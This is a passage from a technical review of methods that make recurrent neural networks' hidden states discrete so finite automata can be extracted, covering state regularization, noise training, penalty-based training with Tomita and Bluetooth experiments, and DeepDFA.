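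The earlier finding by Wang and colleagues (2020) that averages of centroids work better than single centroids suggests the same. Their formula for the prediction sums over sequences of single centroids. But their best network passes on averages, and if it is an LSTM it also passes on a cell state, so it only approximates the finite-state machine in the formula.

Mixtures also helped when the test reviews were much longer than the training reviews. Wang and Niepert trained on reviews cut to ten words and tested on 100 and 200 words. With peepholes alone, the error rose from 28.0% at 100 words to 30.1% at 200. With both peepholes and centroids, it rose only from 26.0% to 26.2%. The centroids added about 14% to the training time per epoch.

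### Memory-less networks on the same tasks

The theorems on exact extraction apply only to networks without a cell state, so results for such networks matter more for extracting automata than results for LSTMs. Wang and Niepert tried state regularization on a simple recurrent network and a GRU, each with as many hidden units as the LSTMs. They report test errors of 31.9% for the simple recurrent network and 13.6% for the GRU. On MNIST, they report that neither network converged within the same number of training epochs.

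The two error figures appear in the discussion of MNIST, but the separate remark about MNIST suggests that they are for IMDB. If so, the regularized GRU made about 50% more mistakes than the regularized LSTM with peepholes, which had an error of 9.2%.

Wang and Niepert take these failures as evidence that a cell state is important. They may be right, but they report no results for a simple network or GRU without centroids, so the centroids could also be the cause. In the earlier MNIST results they list, two networks without a cell state did well. A simple recurrent network with a special initialization had an error of 3.0%, and a GRU with connections that skip over time steps had 0.8%. Reading pixels one by one therefore doesn't require a cell state, although the initialization and the skip connections helped these networks with long sequences.

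### Does accuracy suffer?

Wang and Niepert conclude that state regularization makes networks more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy, and the 2022 article repeats this. Their language-modelling results support the claim for mixtures. They trained networks to predict the next word in 7,500 Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty. The early version of the paper gives these test results:

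| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 85.2 |
| Peepholes only | 86.9 |
| Centroids only | 82.7 |
| Both | 81.3 |

The improvement is modest, as Wang and Niepert say, and the best earlier model in their comparison reached 75.8. The centroids did not hurt performance here, but the networks had 1,000 of them and only 300 hidden units. A mixture of that many centroids can generally vary in all 300 directions, so it restricts the hidden state far less than choosing a single centroid would. The result is therefore very weak evidence about how much performance a network loses when its state is discrete.

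On MNIST, the advantage depended on having many centroids. The combined network's error was 0.8% with 100 centroids and 1.4% with 50, almost the same as the 1.5% for peepholes alone. A version with ten centroids, trained to visualize the transitions, had an error of about 2%. On IMDB, the error was lower with ten centroids (9.2%) than with 50 (9.8%). The early version lists no validation set for either task, so Wang and Niepert may have compared these settings on the test data, which would make the best error rates slightly too low. The tables also give a single number for each setting, without the spread between training runs.

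The claim holds up reasonably well for mixtures with a free cell state, but those networks are not finite automata. The near-discrete networks came closer to being automata, but all of them did worse than an ordinary LSTM. The 2022 article reports these results but keeps the claim without qualification.

On real data, the mixtures also offered a weaker kind of interpretability than a transition table does. For the film reviews, Wang and Niepert list the words that most strongly lead to each centroid. One centroid attracts "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", and another "loved" and "realistic", so these two have an obvious meaning. A third attracts "not", "never" and "italian". The 2022 article acknowledges that only a limited number of the centroids are meaningful.

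## Noise that pushes units to their extremes

Oliva and Lago-Fernández made hidden states discrete by adding noise while training an ordinary Elman network, rather than by adding a part such as thresholds or centroids. Training pushes each unit to one end of its range, where its output is reliable despite the noise, so the hidden vectors end up at a few points without an explicit list of states.

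### Noise scaled by a unit's own activity

With the noise on, the network computes

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + X ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + b)

where X is a fresh vector of normally distributed random numbers at every step, with mean 0 and standard deviation ν, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The noise has the same effect as a random change to each unit's weight from itself. Most of the experiments used ν = 1.

The tanh curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so the same noise does much more damage in the middle:

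| Weighted sum before noise | Output if noise is −1 | Output without noise | Output if noise is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

A unit that stores one bit as +1 or −1 and receives input only from itself, with weight w, loses the bit when noise in the opposite direction exceeds w. At w = 2 this happens in about 2.3% of steps, so the chance of losing the bit within 100 symbols is about 90%. That chance falls to about 13% at w = 3 and about 1% at w = 3.7. The training strings had up to 100 symbols, and a lost bit usually means wrong answers for the rest of the string, so gradient descent should raise w until the unit is well into the flat part of the curve. The network stays smooth throughout, so this needs no pseudo-gradient.

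Training also includes an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a small constant, to the error. This pushes the weights of unnecessary units, and therefore their outputs, to zero. Plain additive noise would work against the penalty, because noise affects a unit most when its output is near zero, and only saturation would protect it. Multiplying the noise by the unit's previous output avoids this conflict because a unit whose output was zero receives no noise.

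The multiplication makes 0 a third safe value, but a unit whose last output was +1 or −1 receives full-strength noise in the next step, so it can't reliably output 0. A unit therefore tends either to stay at 0 or to switch between +1 and −1.

A strong penalty can also silence units that the network needs. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2019), in *On the Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks as Finite State Machines*, used a "shocking" mechanism that reactivates silent units when their silence stops the network from learning. Later they raised the noise gradually from zero and found that they no longer needed the mechanism.

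### Regular languages and addition

The main experiments used 20 recurrent units and an L1 constant of 0.0004. The tasks were the seven Tomita languages, parity (an even number of a's), BxA (strings that start with b and end with a), and addition in bases 2 and 4. For addition, the network reads one digit of each number per step, least significant first, and outputs a digit of the sum.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained each network until it was 100% accurate on both the training and validation data, usually within 500 epochs. Because validation accuracy helped determine when training stopped, it is not a fully independent test of the network, although the sets were large (100,000 symbols for Tomita language 3 and 50,000 for addition).

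The network for language 3 had four active units, each at +1 or −1, and the other 16 units stayed near zero. The network used eight of the 16 patterns that four binary units allow. Minimization reduced these eight patterns to the five states of the correct automaton. The other tasks also yielded correct automata.

In base-4 addition, six active units produced 14 clusters. Only one of the six had substantial weights back into the recurrent layer, and it presumably stores the carry. The task only requires the network to remember the carry, but an Elman network computes its output from the hidden state, so that state must also encode the current digit. Four digits and two carry values make eight states, and the remaining clusters were duplicates.

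### Strings of a million symbols

For each problem, Oliva and Lago-Fernández then tested 20 trained networks on 100 strings of a million symbols. The noise-trained networks stayed at 100% accuracy throughout. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on language 3 and much earlier on BxA.

The result for language 3 is less impressive than it looks because it mostly shows that the network never leaves the dead state once it gets there. If the symbols are random, fewer than one string in 10,000 avoids that state for 100 symbols, and once a string enters it, the correct answer is always "reject". BxA is a better test because the network has to remember the first symbol for the whole string.

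BxA also suggests that the noise was off during testing. With the noise on, a single storage unit with weight w = 5 would lose its bit in about a quarter of strings a million symbols long. The unit would need a weight above 6 to keep its bit in nearly all of the 2,000 runs.

In another test, they started networks at a cluster, disturbed the hidden vector with Gaussian noise of size 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and fed in every possible string of five symbols. The average distance from the expected cluster centre fell almost to zero within a few steps. In plotted trials for language 3, even units that started outside the range from −1 to 1 recovered. However, an average can hide rare failures, and five-symbol strings provide little evidence of stability "for ever".

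### When saturation makes extraction exact

This design does not guarantee exact extraction, because the hidden vectors within a cluster still differ slightly and a network could in principle amplify those differences. But because saturation shrinks differences, one can check a trained network for such amplification with the noise off.

Suppose two hidden vectors differ by at most d in every entry. Unit i's weighted sums then differ by at most Mᵢd, where Mᵢ is the sum of the absolute weights in row i of U. The outputs differ by at most

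slope × Mᵢ × d

where "slope" is the steepest slope of tanh between the two sums. At a sum of 3 the slope is about 0.01, so with Mᵢ = 10 a small difference shrinks to a tenth of its size in one step. At a sum of 1 the slope is 0.42, and the same difference could grow fourfold.

This gives a finite test:

1. Around each cluster's centre, draw a box that contains every vector within r of the centre in each entry. Choose r small enough that the boxes don't overlap.
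2. For each box and symbol, compute the weighted sum zᵢ of every unit from the centre. From anywhere in the box, unit i's output lies between tanh(zᵢ − Mᵢr) and tanh(zᵢ + Mᵢr).
3. Check that these ranges all fit inside one single box.
4. Check that the output layer gives the same verdict throughout each box.

If every check succeeds and the network starts inside a box, it always moves from box to box and so meets the condition for exact extraction on strings of every length. Language 3 needs 24 transition checks, one for each combination of its eight clusters and three symbols (a, b and the separator), and base-4 addition needs 238.

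For active units with centres at +1 and −1, step 3 requires

tanh(|zᵢ| − Mᵢr) ≥ 1 − r

With |zᵢ| = 3 and Mᵢ = 10, a box with r = 0.1 passes easily, since tanh(2) = 0.964. A starting error of 0.1 falls to at most 0.036, then 0.010, then 0.006, which fits the quick recovery in the perturbation tests. A box with r = 0.2 fails, because tanh(1) is only 0.76. The network may still work correctly from there, but the test can't guarantee it. Silent units are not saturated, so they pass only if the penalty has made their incoming weights small enough.

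Oliva and Lago-Fernández relied on sampled points and long strings instead of such bounds. Judging by their evidence, many of their networks would probably pass the test, since training with noise produces the large sums it requires.

Rounding active units to +1 or −1 and silent units to a constant at every step would make extraction exact, but only for the rounded network. The box test covers the original network. Rounding should do less harm here than it did to the networks of Zeng and colleagues, because the clusters are already close to the rounded values.

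### Weights that guarantee a stable automaton

Omlin and Giles (1996) showed in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* that saturated units can implement any DFA exactly. They set by hand the weights of a second-order network with one sigmoid unit per state and one output unit. At any time, the unit for the current state is close to 1 and the other state units are close to 0.

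If symbol a takes state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is +H. Unless the transition leads back to j, unit j also gets a weight of −H from itself, which switches it off. Every unit has an offset of −H/2.

If the rest of the network is ignored, a unit that has to keep its value repeats the map

x → 1 / (1 + exp(−H(x − 0.5)))

which is the same map as for the drifting unit in the section on hard thresholds, so the unit keeps its bit only if H is greater than 4. The other units add some interference, because each "low" unit still outputs slightly more than 0, and these small signals can add up. Raising H makes them smaller, so a large enough H keeps every unit on the correct side of 0.5 for strings of any length.

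Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA in a 101-unit network and tested it on 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made no errors for H above 6.3. Their worst-case formula guarantees correct behaviour at H = 10.4.

That formula assumes that interference never raises the low signals. When the box test is applied to the same construction, H = 10.4 is enough if no more than six states lead to the same state on the same symbol, which is likely when the transitions are random. If nearly all 100 states did so, H would have to be about 17. The conclusion that some finite H works for every DFA still holds.

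Omlin and Giles stress that the proof shows only that such weights exist, not that training can find them. The noise experiments provide some evidence that it can for small automata, in some cases with far fewer units than states.

### Noise that never stops

Noise while a network is in use can limit which languages it recognizes. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen (1998) studied machines with real-valued states that noise disturbs at every step. They counted a machine as recognizing a language if its answer is right with probability at least ½ + ρ on every string, for some fixed ρ > 0. They proved that under very mild continuity conditions on the noise, such a machine can recognize only regular languages, however precise its weights are. An earlier proof by Casey, for bounded noise and error-free answers, contained a mistake.

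They also proved that, conversely, every regular language has a network that recognizes it without error, provided that the noise can never move an entry of the state by more than some small bound. The box test shows why. With |zᵢ| = 3, Mᵢ = 10 and r = 0.1, the network never leaves its boxes even if every weighted sum is disturbed by up to about 0.5 more at every step.

Gaussian noise has no such bound, which changes the result. Maass and Sontag (1998), in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that networks with Gaussian noise, or other noise that can reach a large part of the state space, recognize exactly the definite languages. A language is definite if, for some fixed r, whether a string longer than r belongs to it depends only on the string's last r symbols. For example, the set of strings that end with 0 is definite, but the set of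 strings that begin with 0 is not.

The proof relies on the noise giving at least a fixed probability c, whatever the current state, that the next state comes from one common distribution independent of the past. Each symbol therefore multiplies the influence of the past by at most 1 − c. After enough symbols, two strings that differ only at the beginning lead to almost the same distribution of states, so no output layer can tell them apart reliably. Larger weights reduce c but never make it zero.

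In the one-bit example with w = 3, the unit flips in about 0.135% of steps. After 1,000 steps, it has only about a 53% chance of holding the right bit.

The theorem concerns noise during recognition, so it places no limit on a network trained with noise and used without it, which is deterministic. The noise experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem, even though none of their nine languages is definite and BxA depends on the first symbol in a way the theorem rules out. Noise during training doesn't conflict with the theorem either, because training strings are short and a network can keep its error rate low over 100 symbols. The theorem also assumes noise that doesn't depend on the state. The multiplied noise does, since it vanishes at zero, but the one-bit example shows that active units would forget in the same way.

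### Switching the noise off

Removing the noise after training can hurt performance. In *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026) trained networks to compute functions and steer a particle through a maze, with noise inside the activation function. The networks performed best with the training noise left on. Each unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative, and its output rises steadily when the sum is positive. Noise therefore raises the average output when the sum is near zero, and the trained networks depend on this increase. Without noise, the particle systematically stopped short of its destination.

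Saturated tanh units have a similar bias, but it is useful because removing the noise moves them closer to their extremes. At a weighted sum of 3, the average output is about 0.97 with noise of standard deviation 1 and 0.995 without it. This difference hardly affects a yes-or-no answer, so the finding is more of a warning for tasks with continuous outputs.

Noise can even drive the transitions between states. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes ordinary recurrent networks that imitate processes with random jumps between hidden states. In these networks, groups of units accumulate noise until a few fast units trigger the next jump. In a regular language, the input string determines the correct state, so such randomness can only cause errors.

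### Separating memory from output

*Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2020) adds a second layer that receives both the hidden state and the current symbol. The hidden state no longer has to encode the output, so the automaton becomes a Mealy machine.

For base-10 addition, the noisy Elman network used ten active units. The smallest possible machine of that type needs 20 states and, with 101 possible inputs, has 2,020 transitions. The Dual network used two active units in every base tested.

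They also trained networks to generate arithmetic expressions with at most five levels of nested parentheses. The table gives the average percentage of correct expressions:

| Network | No noise, no L1 | L1 only | Noise only | Noise and L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman, 10 units | 70.5 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 80.7 |
| Elman, 20 units | 79.0 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| Elman, 30 units | 41.7 | 87.4 | 51.2 | 60.7 |
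| Dual, 5 to 15 recurrent units | – | – | 99.2–99.7 | 86.5–93.0 |
| LSTM, 10 units | 83.7 | 47.3 | – | – |
| LSTM, 20 units | 88.7 | 60.1 | – | – |
| LSTM, 30 units | 96.5 | 64.9 | – | – |

At all three sizes, noise improved the Elman networks trained without an L1 penalty but worsened those trained with one. The penalty constant was 0.1, far larger than the 0.0004 in the stability experiments, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández had not tuned it for this task. The Dual networks without a penalty beat every LSTM, but the LSTMs were still improving quickly with size, so a larger one might have matched them.

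The automaton from one of these Dual networks included some transitions with a probability below 0.001, which caused its few grammatical errors. Removing these transitions gives an automaton that always produces correct expressions but no longer describes the network exactly.

Tracking unlimited nesting requires more memory than a finite set of states can provide. In *Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata*, Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández (2024) combine a recurrent network with ideas from pushdown automata and report that the resulting model behaves equivalently to an automaton.

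## A penalty on undecided states

Training with noise discourages undecided hidden states indirectly. Aichernig and colleagues discourage them more directly, by adding a penalty to the loss. Their network passes on a probability distribution over a list of states, and the penalty applies when the distribution isn't clearly concentrated on one state. They then repeat the training with shorter lists to look for the smallest automaton that fits the data.

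### A state distribution as the only memory

At each step, the network computes

hₜ = f(W xₜ + V sₜ₋₁ + b)

ŷₜ = softmax(A hₜ + a)

sₜ = softmax(B hₜ + d)

Here f is either tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The vector ŷₜ holds a probability for each output symbol, and sₜ holds a probability for each of k states. The capital letters are trained matrices, and a, b and d are trained offsets. Before the first symbol, s has probability 1 for a fixed start state and 0 for the others.

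The vector h, which has 256 entries in the experiments, is an intermediate result. The network passes only s to the next time step, so s is the hidden state and the network is memory-less in Wang and Niepert's sense. Since the output depends on the previous state and the current symbol, the network works like a Mealy machine. For the Tomita languages, it outputs "true" or "false" after every symbol.

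For extraction, a hardmax replaces the softmax that produces s. The hidden state is then always one of k one-hot vectors, so the network meets the condition for exact extraction, as a thresholded network does.

Aichernig and colleagues' cell looks more like state regularization than like the earlier work they name as closest, Oliva and Lago-Fernández's noise training. V s is a mixture of the columns of V, weighted by the state probabilities, so each column acts as a learned centroid. The cell differs from state regularization mainly in using a separate matrix, B, to score the states and in adding a penalty to the loss.

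### The penalty in numbers

The loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy(y, ŷ) + C · cross-entropy(hardmax(s), s)

The first part measures how well the network predicts the correct output y. The second compares the state distribution with its own hardmax. Because the hardmax has a single 1, at the largest entry of s, this cross-entropy is simply

−ln(largest entry of s)

The penalty is 0.69 for an even split between two states, −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 for (0.6, 0.4), −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 for (0.99, 0.01), and zero for a distribution with all its weight on one state.

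Undecided states are a problem for extraction because hardening them can change the network's output. Suppose the next output is "true" if 3s₁ − 2 is positive and "false" otherwise, where s₁ is the weight on the first state. With the state (0.6, 0.4), the value is −0.2 and the network outputs "false". The hardmax turns this state into (1, 0), so the value becomes 1 and the output changes to "true". With (0.99, 0.01), the value is 0.97, so the output is "true" before and after hardening.

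The penalty strengthens whichever state has the highest score, even if it is the wrong one. At (0.6, 0.4), gradient descent on the penalty raises the first state's score and lowers the second's, and only the prediction error can reverse this. A large C could therefore prevent the network from correcting early mistakes. Aichernig and colleagues used C = 0.001 except for one Bluetooth device, where they used 0.01.

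They also argue that the penalty encourages the network to use as few states as possible, but the formula doesn't directly support this. The penalty is zero whether the network visits two states or 50, as long as it is completely certain of each one. DOLCE's entropy term, by contrast, did favour using fewer states because it applied to the priors.

Training may still indirectly favour re-use. Each state has its own offset in d, and the penalty raises the offset of the leading state at every step. This makes that state more likely to lead after other strings too.

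### Stopping when the hardened network is right

After each epoch, the program switches to hardmax mode and runs the network on all the training strings. Training stops when every output is correct or after a maximum number of epochs. Gradient descent uses the softmax version, but the accuracy of that version doesn't affect when training stops.

The extraction algorithm then runs the hardened network on the same strings and records the old state, symbol, output and new state of every transition. No two records can conflict in hardmax mode, and every recorded output is correct because accuracy is 100%. The automaton therefore reproduces the outputs of every training string.

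Zeng and colleagues' network lost accuracy when they added thresholds after training. Under this stopping rule, a network that lost accuracy in hardmax mode would keep training.

The guarantee covers only the training data. Aichernig and colleagues hold nothing back for validation, since they want an automaton that explains all their data. If a state and symbol never occur together in the data, the table has no entry for that pair. One could fill these gaps by running the network for one step from every state, but no data would support the new entries.

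The rule also requires consistent data. If the same inputs lead to different outputs in two training strings, no deterministic machine can reach 100%, and training runs until the epoch limit.

### The search for the smallest automaton

The 2022 version of the method required the number of states in advance. The 2024 version starts from an upper bound computed from the data. It merges the training strings into a prefix tree, in which strings share a path until they differ, and counts the nodes. The tree is itself an automaton that reproduces the data, so the smallest automaton that does so can't have more states than the tree has nodes.

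For the strings 10010 and 100010, which share the prefix 100, the tree has nine nodes. The search then goes as follows:

1. Give s one entry per node and train a network. If training reaches the epoch limit without success, start again with new random weights, up to ten times.
2. Extract the automaton and minimize it.
3. If the result is smaller than the best automaton so far, shorten s to that number of states and repeat.
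4. Stop when a network with n entries again yields an automaton with n states, or when all ten attempts in a round fail.

In the "best-effort" version, each round ends with the first successful network. The "exhaustive" version always trains all ten and keeps the smallest automaton.

A small automaton is only as good as the data. Suppose the language is "no 000", with the correct output after every symbol. Its minimal automaton has four states, but the following three-state machine reproduces all the outputs for the two strings above:

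| State | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P (start) | "false", go to Q | "true", go to Q |
| Q | "true", go to R | "false", go to P |
| R | "true", go to P | no data |

This machine rejects the string 0, which is in the language. Even a perfect search for the smallest machine would therefore return a wrong answer here, and only more strings would correct it.

The last step of the search also doesn't prove that the automaton is the smallest one. A network with n entries may use n states even if n − 1 would be enough, and the search never tries n − 1 entries unless an extracted automaton is that small. Even if it did, failed training runs would not prove that no automaton with n − 1 states exists.

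### Results on the Tomita languages

Aichernig and colleagues trained networks either on the strings that L\* had used to learn each automaton, including its tests of proposed automata, or on random strings. They first gave s the correct number of entries, and obtained the correct minimal automaton for all seven Tomita languages from both kinds of data. Each training run took between one second and about five minutes.

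This result is less impressive than it looks, because they varied the number of layers and the activation function, and increased the number of random strings from 10, until the extracted automaton was correct. Somebody who doesn't already know the automaton couldn't check this, and could only adjust the settings until training converges.

The runs with an unknown number of states are a better test. The best-effort search ran ten times for each language and kind of data, with new random strings each time. The epoch limit was 100, and figures in brackets are for a repeat with a limit of 200. Times are averages over the successful searches.

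| Language | L\* strings | Successes in 10 | Average time | Random strings | Successes in 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10 | 36 s | 10 | 10 | 4 s |
| 2 | 73 | 10 | 2 min | 100 | 10 | 45 s |
| 3 | 111 | 9 | 43 min | 500 | 10 | 43 min |
| 4 | 83 | 8 | 21 min | 50 | 8 | 5 min |
| 5 | 91 | 1 (8) | 4 min (37 min) | 50 | 10 | 5 min |
| 6 | 68 | 10 | 2 min | 20 | 10 | 24 s |
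| 7 | 115 | 6 (10) | 33 min (31 min) | 50 | 8 | 4 min |

Of the 160 searches, 138 succeeded, and all 138 returned the correct minimal automaton. The other 22 reported that they had not converged, so a user would know to try again with a higher limit.

Language 5, which requires the network to track two parities, was the hardest to learn from L\* data. In the first round, nine of the ten searches failed because none of their 90 networks fitted the data within 100 epochs. Doubling the epoch limit raised the number of successful searches from one to eight. If training runs succeed independently, this corresponds to an increase in the success rate per run from about 1% to about 15%.

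The length of s probably contributed to the difficulty. The prefix tree for these 91 strings has 436 nodes, so the first network had 436 possible states for a language that needs four. When s had four entries, one training run on the same strings took only 16 epochs.

The networks used few of their available entries, even when they had hundreds. Before minimization, the largest automaton listed had 13 states and came from a network with about 740 entries. Nearly all the successful searches reached the minimal automaton in the first round, and the second round only confirmed it.

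Wang and Niepert's GRUs failed on languages 5 and 6 with more than 1,600 training strings for each, while this method learned language 6 from 20. But Wang and Niepert's networks received only one label per string, whereas the networks here received one after every symbol. Twenty strings with an average length of 5.5 give about 110 labels, and each label is close to the symbols that determine it. This makes the task easier for gradient descent, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two architectures.

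### Three Bluetooth devices

Aichernig and colleagues also learned models of three Bluetooth Low Energy chips, from Cypress, Texas Instruments and Nordic. The inputs are ten kinds of message, such as a connection request or a termination request, and the outputs are the chip's replies. The Cypress chip answers a version request only once per connection, so its model needs three states: not connected, connected before a version request, and connected after one. The models of the other two chips need five states each.

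The reference models came from running L\* on the physical chips. To save time, Aichernig and colleagues generated the random data with random walks on these models instead of on the chips. The L\* data came from the chips, but lost or delayed packets had made some recordings inconsistent, and they removed every recording that contradicted the reference model. The networks' data therefore contained none of the noise of real devices.

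When given the correct number of states, the method again found the correct automaton for every chip with both kinds of data. The table shows the results when the number of states was unknown, with a limit of 200 epochs. A search counts as confirmed if its last two rounds yielded automata of the same size.

| Chip | Data | Searches confirmed, of 10 | Correct automata | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
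| Cypress | L\*, 272 sequences | 10 | 10 | 1.5 min |
| Cypress | random, 100 | 9 | 6 | 25 min |
| Texas Instruments | L\*, 473 | 10 | 1 | 57 min |
| Texas Instruments | L\*, 473, exhaustive | 8 | 7 | 3 h 41 min |
| Texas Instruments | random, 1,000 | 9 | 7 | 13 h |
| Nordic | L\*, 447 | 10 | 10 | 6 min |
| Nordic | random, 1,500 | 10 | 10 | 4 h |

For the Texas Instruments chip, nine of the ten best-effort searches on L\* data confirmed an automaton with six or seven states, although five are enough. These automata reproduced all the training data, so nothing in the output revealed the problem. The exhaustive version reduced such errors to one in eight confirmed searches but took about four times as long.

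Four confirmed searches on random data, three for the Cypress chip and one for the Texas Instruments chip, returned an automaton of the right size with some wrong transitions. In these cases the data were incomplete, as in the example with the strings 10010 and 100010. Aichernig and colleagues recommend testing a learned automaton against the real system and adding more data where necessary.

The long running times come largely from the prefix tree. For the Nordic chip's random data, the tree had about 14,000 nodes, so the first network had about 14,000 possible states for a five-state machine. Starting with 100 possible states instead cut one search from three hours to 11 minutes. The tree's size is a guaranteed upper bound on the number of states, but for a small machine, even a guess that is far too high can be far below that bound.

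### Comparison with a classical learner

RPNI, a standard algorithm from the early 1990s, also learns an automaton from a fixed set of strings. It starts from the same prefix tree and merges states as long as the merged machine still fits the data. Aichernig and colleagues ran a version for Mealy machines on the same random data as their networks. They measured how many transitions the learned and correct automata share, as a percentage of all transitions in either.

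| Chip | Shared transitions, network | Shared transitions, RPNI | Average states, RPNI | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress | 95.2% | 48.7% | 6.4 | 3 |
| Texas Instruments | 95.6% | 71.4% | 9.0 | 5 |
| Nordic | 100% | 84.5% | 6.2 | 5 |

On the Tomita languages, the networks scored 100% and RPNI scored between 91% and 100%, with 100% on languages 2, 3 and 5. On language 3, RPNI took about a hundredth of a second, while the network search took 43 minutes. Even for the Bluetooth chips, RPNI averaged at most 0.2 seconds, compared with up to 13 hours for the networks.

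The networks' advantage on the Bluetooth data is large, but the comparison favours them. The scores leave out the searches that did not converge, while RPNI always returns an answer. Aichernig and colleagues also chose the amount of random data to suit the networks.

The third advantage is probably more important. Every random Bluetooth sequence ended with a termination request, which takes the chip back to its start state. Aichernig and colleagues used this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the last state of each sequence towards the start state. They don't mention giving RPNI the same information. RPNI could have used it by first merging the end of every branch with the root of the tree. For the Nordic chip, that would have been 1,500 correct merges.

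Methods based on SAT solvers are more relevant competitors than RPNI, which merges states greedily and doesn't search for the smallest automaton. They translate the question "is there an automaton with k states that fits these data?" into a logical formula, and the solver finds a solution or proves that there is none. Aichernig and colleagues mention such methods but don't compare their networks with them. For machines with three to five states, a solver might well be faster, and it could prove that its answer is minimal.

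### How much the penalty contributes

Aichernig and colleagues also tested adding a second hidden layer and replacing tanh with ReLU. With the second layer, they could learn language 6 from 20 random strings instead of 50 when the number of states was known. But when the number of states was unknown and the data came from L\*, the second layer reduced the number of successes from ten to eight and more than doubled the average time. Learning language 7 took 80 random strings with ReLU, compared with 50 with tanh.

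They never varied C on the same task and report no run with C = 0, so it is impossible to tell how much of their success comes from the penalty rather than from the narrow hidden state and the rule that training stops only when the hardened network is right.

With C = 0.001, an undecided state of (0.6, 0.4) adds only 0.0005 to the loss, while predicting the correct output with probability 0.6 adds 0.51. This suggests that the penalty plays a minor role, at least while the network still makes errors, except on weights that receive hardly any other gradient. Even a tiny penalty can move those weights because the network was trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight separately.

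An older experiment did include runs without the penalty. Frasconi, Gori and colleagues (1996), in *Representation of Finite State Automata in Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*, used a hidden state made of sigmoid units, so that a pattern of high and low values stands for a state. A layer of Gaussian units sits between one hidden state and the next, and each Gaussian unit responds to one input symbol combined with one active state unit. The penalty for a state unit with value x is

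max(0, (x − 0.1)(0.9 − x))

The penalty for one unit is 0.16 at x = 0.5, 0.15 at x = 0.6, and zero when x is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The total penalty P is the sum of this term over all units, steps and training strings. Unlike the penalty on a state distribution, the unit penalty has zero slope at the midpoint, so it does not push a unit that is at exactly 0.5.

Frasconi and colleagues also avoided strengthening early mistakes, by phasing the penalty in as the prediction error E falls:

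cost = E + λP / (1 + exp((E − E₀)/κ))

where λ, E₀ and κ are constants. With E₀ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, for example, the penalty has 0.7% of its full weight at an error of 1 and 98% at an error of 0.1. DOLCE's annealing rule follows the same principle, but C stays constant in the method of Aichernig and colleagues.

On Tomita language 4, a network with two state units and no penalty formed six fairly large clusters and classified 96.0% of the test strings correctly. With the penalty, it formed four small clusters, one for each state of the correct automaton, plus one stray cluster, and classified 100% correctly. In a network with three units, the unit values spread over the whole range without the penalty, but with it none fell between 0.1 and 0.9. These results come from single networks on one language, but they are direct evidence that a penalty can make hidden states discrete.

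The same study shows that a decided state need not be a correct one. With only Tomita's original training strings, between 15 and 24 per language, every extracted automaton fitted its training set. But only languages 1 and 4 gave perfect results on all 8,190 strings of one to 12 symbols, and for language 4 only with five state units. With seven and eight units, accuracy on language 4 was 57.6% and 58.5%, although the penalty had reached zero, compared with 54.4% for a machine that rejects every string.

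Frasconi and colleagues solved this by adding 5% of all strings of up to ten symbols, about 100 per language, to the training data. Five-unit networks then learned all the remaining languages perfectly.

A penalty of zero also guarantees decided states only on the training strings. On longer strings, a unit could still drift to an intermediate value. Frasconi and colleagues derived conditions on the weights that would prevent this for strings of any length, but the penalty doesn't enforce them. Aichernig and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding the softmax version and keeping only the hardened machine, which can't drift.

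### A network as a search tool

Most work on extraction starts with a trained network. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, several of them from the same group, also take this approach in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They query a trained network with an active learning algorithm to obtain a model that helps explain and verify it.

Constrained training uses the network only to find an automaton. The user doesn't need the network afterwards, so its behaviour on new strings doesn't matter. Exact extraction is still useful because testing the hardened network also tests the automaton, so the program can check a candidate after every epoch without extracting it first.

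For this purpose, the method needs to find better automata than other search methods, or find them faster, but it doesn't need to match an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews. So far, the evidence for better automata is limited to three small Bluetooth models, and the method is far slower than RPNI. Aichernig and colleagues themselves recommend L\* whenever one can reliably query the real system. Other gradient-based methods may do better, since Umili and Capobianco's *DeepDFA* reports better scaling and more tolerance of noise than combinatorial search.

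Aichernig and colleagues say they use a network mainly because they eventually want to learn systems that are only partly discrete, such as a controller with a few modes but complicated continuous behaviour within each one. Gradient descent could train the discrete and continuous parts together, with the penalty applied only to the modes. They leave this to future work and say that other methods may be more suitable for large, purely discrete systems.

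## Recurrent networks that are relaxed automata

The network of Aichernig and colleagues passes on only a distribution over states, but it computes that distribution with a hidden layer of 256 units. DeepDFA (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) has no such layer, and its trainable weights are a soft version of the transition table.

### A trainable transition table

DeepDFA has k states and one k × k matrix T[a] for each input symbol a. The entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j on a. A vector v holds the probability that each state accepts. The network starts with all its weight on one fixed state and computes

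hₜ = hₜ₋₁ T[xₜ]

yₜ = hₜ · v

Gradient descent adjusts unrestricted scores θ and φ. At temperature τ, a softmax of θ/τ turns each row of scores into transition probabilities, and a sigmoid of φ/τ gives the acceptance probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy between the last y and the label, with no penalty term. It equals −ln y for a string in the language and −ln(1 − y) for any other string.

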